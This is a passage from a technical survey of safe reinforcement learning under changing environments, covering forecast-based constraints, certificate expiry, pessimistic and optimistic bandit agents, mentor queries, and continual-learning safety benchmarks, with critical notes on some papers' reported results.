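| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints account for 98% of the total reduction in violations. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the remaining violations but lost another 8% of reward. Its detector read the current context directly from the simulator, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent could recognize a change by itself.

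*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) develops the idea that agents can adapt only so fast. The agent forecasts how far the context will move and divides this by the largest move from which it has reliably recovered in training. If the ratio exceeds 1, a shield blocks more actions. For example, if the forecast move is 0.9 and the agent has reliably recovered from moves of up to 0.6, the ratio is 1.5, so the shield blocks more actions.

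Tomashevskiy reports fewer violations mainly in the short periods around a change. In the main test, the context had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so the agent could not have predicted when the next switch would come. The capacity estimate can also go out of date, because an agent that once recovered quickly may later learn more slowly.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) adds a probability guarantee. The agent forecasts a range of contexts that should contain the true one with probability $1-\alpha$. For each of the next $n$ steps it predicts a distance to other vehicles that the true distance should fall below with probability at most $q$. If it finds an action sequence that is safe throughout the range, the next $n$ steps are safe with probability at least

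$$1 - \alpha - nq.$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, $q = 1\%$ and $n = 10$, this is 85%. Over 100 steps, the bound on the chance of a violation adds up to 150%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also requires the context to stay constant within each episode and both predictions to be well calibrated. The method calibrates its range on recent episodes, so the range can be too narrow when the context changes in a way those episodes don't contain.

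The experiments compared versions of the method with a 30% chance of a context change between episodes.

| Version | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% |
| Constraint based on current context | 2.74% |
| Forecast without calibration | 2.03% |
| Full method | 0.21% |

Adapting to the current context brought a large gain over fixed constraints, and forecasting alone added little. The calibrated range, which allows for forecast error, brought the largest proportional gain. These results come from three random seeds.

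Further tests used other road layouts, but the table of those results seems to contain an error. For the highway layout, it gives averages of 11.76% without the safety layer and 0.34% with it. These are exactly the averages of the merging runs that the paper lists in detail, yet the table's row for merging has different numbers.

### What each method must assume about change

| Method | Proved | Tested on | Assumption about change |
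|---|---|---|---|
| TVSafeOpt | Safety at every step | Two simulations | A known limit on change per step |
| ETSO | Safety under four conditions | Simulation, small drone | Infrequent, detectable changes that the current controller survives |
| LBA-CBF | Safety if the filter retains a pessimistic enough model | Simulation, small drone, model car | A suitable model in the bank for every new condition |
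| LILAC+ | Compliance with its constraints, if they are correct | Driving simulator | Bounded change that the agent can forecast |
| Adjustment speed | A conditional link between forecast change and risk | Driving simulator | Change that the agent can forecast, and a capacity estimate that stays valid |
| Forecast constraints | Probability of safety over $n$ steps | Driving simulator | Change only between episodes, in a predictable pattern |

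None of the forecasting methods has a reported test on hardware, so forecasting changes in a physical system's safety limits remains a proposal.

Expiry dates work best for gradual drift, because engineers can often estimate how fast a part wears. A trigger that compares the latest result with the average reacts more slowly. If a fixed controller's score falls by 0.01 per round, it has fallen by 0.10 after ten rounds, but the latest result is only about 0.05 below the average. That delay is harmless if the safety margin is 0.5 but dangerous if it is only 0.05.

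The advantage reverses when change is abrupt. If a score could drop by 0.5 at any step, the drift limit has to be 0.5, so a margin of 0.5 lasts a single step. TVSafeOpt allows a different limit for each step, which helps if the designer knows when changes will come, such as during scheduled maintenance. Otherwise, the agent needs a backup that works after the change and enough time to switch to it.

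Undetected change is the hardest case for methods that depend on surprise. ETSO observes only the setting it is using, so if a fault makes other settings unsafe, their certificates stay in place until the agent tries one. Making false alarms rare doesn't solve this. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that one failure detector's calibration limits its false alarms but doesn't guarantee that it catches failures. The paper also notes that raising an alarm threshold just to reduce interventions can hide a decline in safety. Expiry works even when the agent notices nothing, but it relies entirely on the drift limit. Observations can show that this limit is too low, but not that it will be high enough in the future.

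A limit on total change is easier to satisfy but gives less protection. For one class of CMDPs, *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) bounds the accumulated violation over $K$ episodes at order $K^{7/8}B^{1/4}$, where $B$ is the total change, which the agent doesn't have to know. If $B$ stays fixed, halving the bound on the average violation takes 256 times as many episodes. If the environment changes at a constant rate, $B$ grows in proportion to $K$, and the bound on the accumulated violation grows faster than $K$. Similarly, *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) reports that sublinear regret is generally impossible in optimization when the objective keeps changing.

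Used together, expiry could cover slow wear and a trigger could cover sudden faults. The backup would still need its own certificate, which can also expire. With a margin of 0.5 and a drift of 0.01 per step, the agent has to run the backup at least once every 50 steps to know that it still works, even if the backup earns less reward than the controller it would replace.

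## Whether a pessimistic agent stays competent as its environment changes

When a certificate expires, the agent knows that it should stop trusting an option, but it still has to find out which options are now good. A pessimist may lack the data to do so. The argument runs as follows:

1. To stay competent in a changing environment, an agent needs fresh data about its options, including those it isn't using.
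2. Fresh data about an unused option can come only from trying it, from generalization, or from others, such as a mentor.
3. Pessimism discourages the agent from trying unused options.
4. A purely pessimistic agent with no other source of data therefore falls behind.

### The two arms after a change

Suppose that A's mean in the two-arm example falls from 0.60 to 0.30, while B's remains 0.80. A's lower bound also falls, but never below 0.28, so it stays above B's lower bound of −0.13. The pessimistic agent therefore keeps choosing A and earns an average of 0.50 less per round than it would from B, compared with 0.20 less before the change.

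Forgetting old data doesn't help a pessimistic agent. If the agent cuts the weight of each result by 1% a round, B's four samples count as 1.5 after 100 rounds. B's interval then widens to run from −0.57 to 1.67, which makes B less attractive to a pessimist, though more attractive to an optimist.

Forgetting can even cause lock-in. Suppose B had 100 old samples with a mean of 0.50, which give it a lower bound of 0.36. A pessimistic agent that remembered everything would switch to B after about 83 pulls of A. One that kept only the last 100 rounds could have no data left on B by then, in which case it would stay with A.

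### Testing the premises

An agent doesn't always need new data to stay competent. If arm A's mean reward is 0.30 higher than arm B's and neither mean can move by more than 0.10, A remains the better arm. An agent can also stay competent if it knows the schedule of changes, or if it recognizes a situation it has met before and still remembers what worked. It does need new data when changes are large, new and hard to predict.

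The list of data sources is complete almost by definition, if "others" covers everything the agent can observe without acting. But generalization can mislead the agent after its environment changes. If it had learned that A and B rise and fall together, it would take A's fall as evidence that B had got worse too.

Pessimism about reward discourages an agent from trying unused options, but pessimism about safety doesn't have to. SafeOpt deliberately tests uncertain inputs once it has certified them as safe, and OptPess-LP adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. The argument is therefore strong against an agent that picks the option with the highest lower bound on reward and sees only the results of its own choices. An agent that is pessimistic only about safety can keep up with changes inside its safe set, and falls behind only if the better option is outside it.

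### Optimists that forget

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyse two optimistic rules for rewards that change abruptly at unknown times. Discounted UCB gives each result a weight that shrinks with age. Sliding-window UCB uses only the last $\tau$ rounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, it pulls the arm with the highest value of

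$$\bar X_t(\tau,i) + \sqrt{\frac{\xi\log\min(t,\tau)}{N_t(\tau,i)}},$$

where $\bar X_t(\tau,i)$ is arm $i$'s average reward within the window, $N_t(\tau,i)$ is its number of pulls there, and $\xi$ is a constant of about one half. As a neglected arm's old pulls drop out of the window, its bonus grows until the agent tries it again.

Regret is now measured against whichever arm is best in each round. If the means change $\Upsilon$ times in $T$ rounds and the designer knows both numbers, a window of $2\sqrt{T\log T/\Upsilon}$ rounds keeps regret to order $\sqrt{\Upsilon T\log T}$. Over a million rounds, this window is about 2,350 rounds long if the means change ten times and 235 if they change a thousand times. The bound for discounted UCB is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$.

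Garivier and Moulines also prove that an agent can't have very low regret in a fixed environment and still notice every change. If its regret over $T$ rounds is $R$ when nothing changes, its regret is at least of order $T/R$ in some similar environment where a neglected arm becomes the best for a while. For ordinary UCB, that is $T/\log T$. After a million rounds with arms worth 0.60 and 0.40, UCB1 tries the weaker arm only about once every 16,000 rounds, so it could completely miss a long improvement in that arm.

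In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, one arm was worth 0.5 throughout and another 0.3. A third was worth 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it was worth 0.9. Ordinary UCB found the improved arm quickly because it had rarely tried that arm, so the arm's interval was still wide. But it took a very long time to return to the 0.5 arm after the third arm got worse. The two forgetting rules adapted much faster overall.

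### How much change an agent can follow

Rewards may also drift, or change by small amounts very often. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total amount of change instead of the number of changes. Their variation budget $V$ caps the sum

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_i\left|\mu_{t+1,i}-\mu_{t,i}\right| \le V.$$

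The lowest achievable worst-case regret is provably of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a factor logarithmic in the number of arms $K$.

The $T^{2/3}$ comes from a construction that divides the rounds into batches of length $b$ and, in each batch, makes one randomly chosen arm better than the rest by about $1/\sqrt b$. This advantage is too small for the agent to identify the arm reliably before the batch ends, so its regret is about $\sqrt b$ per batch and $T/\sqrt b$ in total. Shorter batches increase the total regret but use more of the variation budget $V$. The shortest batches the budget allows have length about $(T/V)^{2/3}$, which gives a regret of about $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

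With a fixed budget, halving the average loss per round takes eight times as many rounds. If change continues at a constant rate, $V$ and regret both grow in proportion to $T$, so no algorithm's average loss tends to zero in the worst case. Garivier and Moulines' bounds also grow linearly with $T$ when abrupt changes occur at a constant rate. Competence then means keeping the average loss small, since even an optimistic agent can't eliminate it.

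An agent can reach the best rate without optimism. Rexp3, from Besbes and colleagues, explores at random and discards everything it has learned at regular intervals. In their two-arm simulations with a fixed budget, regret grew as about $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.67}$. When the budget grew as $\sqrt T$, regret grew as $T^{0.92}$, faster than the predicted $T^{0.83}$ over the horizons they tried. Optimistic agents can use the same budget to set how fast they forget. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) sets the discount factor of discounted UCB to $1-K^{-1/3}(T/V)^{-2/3}$. For two arms, a million rounds and a budget of 3, the effective memory is about 6,100 rounds.

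### Why changing MDPs call for more optimism

In an MDP, an optimist that forgets old data can still perform very badly. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) gives an example that amounts to two rooms joined by a door, with two buttons in each room. At any time, one button in each room opens the door and the other does nothing, but the buttons sometimes swap roles. The agent could always get to the other room in one step by pressing the correct button.

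With unlucky timing, the agent presses each button almost only when that button does nothing. With a window of 100 steps, it can then estimate that the better button opens the door once in 26 tries and the other never does, so the estimated journey takes 26 steps instead of one. This matters because UCRL2's regret bound grows with the diameter. The usual confidence intervals reduce the problem but don't remove it, since every model inside them can still have a diameter that grows almost as fast as the square root of the window's length.

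The remedy is to widen the confidence set for the transition probabilities by $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.2$, the agent can assume that a button works ten percentage points more often than its data suggest. This assumption alone shortens the estimated journey from 26 steps to about seven.

The proof considers two cases at the start of each episode. If the widened set contains the current transition probabilities, the optimistic plan has a reasonable diameter. If it doesn't, the environment must have changed considerably within the window, and a limited variation budget allows this only so often. The regret is of order

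$$D_{\max}\,(B_r+B_p+1)^{1/4}\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\,T^{3/4},$$

ignoring logarithms, where $D_{\max}$ is the largest diameter at any time, and $B_r$ and $B_p$ are the variation budgets for rewards and transitions. Halving the average loss takes 16 times as many steps under this bound. A second algorithm achieves the same rate without knowing the budgets, by using a bandit algorithm to choose the window and the amount of widening.

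Widening the set of models doesn't help a pessimistic agent the way it helps an optimistic one. If the agent planned for the worst model in the wider set, the other room would look even harder to reach. The guarantee also assumes a finite diameter, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time, so it covers changing environments only if they have no traps.

### The permanent cost of exploration

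In a fixed environment, an optimist tries inferior arms less and less often, but with a fixed window it has to keep trying them at a steady rate. The table shows the expected result over 100,000 rounds with $\xi = 0.5$, assuming the observed averages match the true means. Arm A is worth 0.60, arm B is worth 0.40, and each pull of B carries a one in 10,000 chance of permanent ruin.

| Data the optimist uses | Pulls of B | Reward lost | Chance of ruin |
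|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 134 | 27 | 1.3% |
| Last 1,000 rounds | 5,100 | 1,020 | 40% |
| Last 100 rounds | 17,100 | 3,420 | 82% |

Trying B from time to time loses some reward but lets the agent notice when B improves, which may make the loss worthwhile. However, if each trial carries a fixed chance of harm, the probability that harm occurs at least once approaches one as the trials continue.

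The total risk of ruin can stay below one if the chance of ruin per trial falls fast enough. For example, if the $n$th trial had a $0.01/n^2$ chance of ruin, the total risk would stay below 1.7% over infinitely many trials. In a fixed environment, experience might lower the chance this quickly. In a changing environment, old evidence of safety goes out of date, so the agent needs some other reason to believe that each new trial is safer than the last.

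### Ways out for a pessimist

The simplest remedy is to test unused options in the safe set on a schedule. Suppose the pessimist bases its bounds on the last 100 results for A and the last five for B, and tests B once every 28 rounds. While A is worth 0.60 and B is worth 0.40, the tests reduce its total reward by about 71 units over 10,000 rounds. If A then falls to 0.30 and B rises to 0.80, five new tests raise B's lower bound to 0.19, above A's 0.16. The agent switches after about 140 rounds, having lost about 70 units. Without tests, it would lose 5,000 units over the next 10,000 rounds.

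If one such change comes every 10,000 rounds, the best interval between tests is about 28 rounds. If changes come a quarter as often, the best interval doubles. The agent must also keep its test results for long enough. If it kept only the last 100 rounds for both arms, it would never have more than four results for B, which would give a lower bound of 0.12. It would then go on testing B and never switch to it.

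Scheduled tests are the best of these remedies when a bad result loses the agent only some reward. They don't help with options outside the safe set, and B's safety certificate must be current at every test.

A simulator lets an agent try any option without harm, but someone has to update the simulator after the real environment changes. If the engineers don't know that B has improved, simulated pulls of B will only confirm the old estimate. Simulators are therefore more useful for preparing an agent for changes its designers can foresee, such as a worn tyre or a heavier load.

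After a change, a pessimist can sometimes adapt through passive observation alone. If it saw a reward from both arms every round, averaging 0.30 for A and 0.80 for B, it would switch to B after 15 rounds, even with the old data included. But a doctor can't see how a patient would have responded to a different drug. The doctor can learn from other doctors' patients only if some of those doctors are still trying the drug, and none will be if they are all equally pessimistic.

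### When the agent stops asking its mentor

A mentor can also supply fresh data, but Cohen and Hutter's agent and Mentee both ask the mentor with a probability that tends to zero. This is a benefit in their theorems because it saves the human's time. But if the environment never stops changing, it can also leave the agent with increasingly outdated information.

Suppose an agent asks its mentor for help with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. After a million steps, it has an even chance of not asking during the next million. If the probability were $1/\sqrt t$, it would then be asking about once every thousand steps, which is still too seldom if the best action changes every 500 steps. Garivier and Moulines' lower bound concerns bandit arms rather than mentors, but it holds for a similar reason, which is that an agent that seldom checks an option can miss a change for a long time.

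The mentor theorems don't have this problem if the agent's set of world-models is broad enough. Cohen and Hutter allow the environment to depend on the whole history, so a model can include the pattern of change. If A and B swap values every thousand rounds, for instance, the rule that describes the swaps stays true even though "A is worth 0.60" is false half the time. Once the agent has learned that rule, it doesn't need to ask the mentor again after each swap. The same holds for random changes if the agent has learned how often they happen and which observations reveal them.

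This answer assumes that the agent's set of models includes the true pattern and that the agent sees enough changes to learn it. An agent that considers only fixed environments can become confident in a model that later stops being true. The agent also can't use past choices to predict a change that depends on the mentor's private information, such as a switch to B after the mentor reads a news report that the agent can't see.

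A practical agent should therefore keep asking at some minimum rate. One request per thousand steps adds up to a thousand requests every million steps, for as long as the agent runs. Asking only after a surprise would take fewer requests, but the agent would then, like ETSO, miss changes in options it isn't using.

### Keeping skills and constraints

To stay competent, an agent may also need to keep old skills, because earlier conditions may return. An agent that discards old data has to relearn those skills each time. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) tests whether learning algorithms can keep their skills and still satisfy their safety constraints through repeated changes.

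The experiments use three simulated environments. In the first, a two-legged "half-cheetah" has to run without exceeding 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps, it either loses its front or back leg or regains the missing one. The second is similar, but uses a four-legged "ant" that loses two legs at a time and has a limit of 2.6 metres per second. In the third, a robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, with 2 million steps for each task, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost is the angle at which the mug tilts.

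Two of the eight methods are new, and both build on elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After each task, EWC estimates how important each network weight was, then penalizes later changes to the important ones. Safe EWC also subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) doesn't change the reward, but it less strongly protects weights associated with costly behaviour. The other methods include PPO with a Lagrange multiplier (PPO-Lag), a version that adjusts the multiplier with a feedback controller (CPPO-PID), and experience replay, which mixes old data into training. "Forgetting" is the drop in performance between leaving a task and returning to it, as a share of what the agent had gained.

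| Method | Cheetah reward | Cheetah forgetting | Cheetah cost | Arm success | Arm forgetting | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 0.03 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
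| Experience replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.51 | 126,259 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that satisfying constraints is fundamentally in tension with avoiding forgetting. Their evidence is mixed. On the cheetah, CPO kept costs low and forgot far more than any other method, but CPPO-PID also kept costs low and forgot no more than plain PPO. On the ant, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID forgot almost nothing. The arm shows a clearer conflict between safety and competence, since the three methods with the lowest costs hardly ever completed the tasks. Their low forgetting scores are weak evidence of retention because they had learned so little. Each result averages five runs, and the arm's costs varied so much that the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

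Changing the task also caused violations when the safety rule stayed the same. CPO's violations jumped when the arm switched from the tap task to the button task, and again when the button task returned. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but succeeded in only 14% of attempts.

Coursey and colleagues found many more violations when they added the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. They attribute the increase to the penalty being too weak, but the results match those of PPO with EWC to every reported digit, so the increase needs a different explanation. If the added term didn't depend on the network's weights, it would have no effect on training, which would produce this match.

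In the benchmark, agents are told when each task begins, and only their average cost is limited. None of the methods chooses actions by their worst plausible value, so the results don't directly test the argument about pessimism. They do show that an agent can easily meet a constraint by failing at its task.

### Limiting change to what the agent can handle

Tomashevskiy's adjustment-speed method, introduced in the previous section, blocks more actions when the forecast move in context, $A_t$, exceeds the agent's estimated capacity to adapt, $C$. It allows an action only if the predicted safety cost is at most

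$$\tau_0 - \lambda\max\left(0,\;\frac{A_t}{C}-1\right),$$

where $\tau_0$ is the normal limit and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the limit tightens. With $\tau_0 = 0.3$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and a forecast move 1.5 times the capacity, the limit falls to 0.2. The full method also subtracts a penalty from the reward during training when the forecast move exceeds the capacity.

In the main test, the highway merge, each version trained for 20,000 steps with ten random seeds. The table gives the violation rate in the first 1,000 steps after traffic conditions switch, the rate from 3,000 to 5,000 steps after the switch, and the highest rate in any 1,000 consecutive steps.

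| Version | First 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Reward penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

These figures are hard to interpret. With a 50% chance of a switch at every step, each 1,000-step period contained hundreds of switches, so its violation rate can't show how the agent recovers from a single switch. Without a safety mechanism, the violation rate was about the same in both periods. The reward-penalty and shield-only rows also contradict the stated definitions, because the highest rate over any 1,000 steps can't be lower than the average rate over particular 1,000-step periods.

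The idea is reasonable for an agent that needs time to relearn, but it can create another form of lock-in. If the shield restricts the agent during every large change, the agent may never show that it could have adapted without the shield, and its estimated capacity may stay too low. The tests also don't include a full analysis of task performance, so a car that avoided violations by rarely completing a merge could score as well as one that merged safely.
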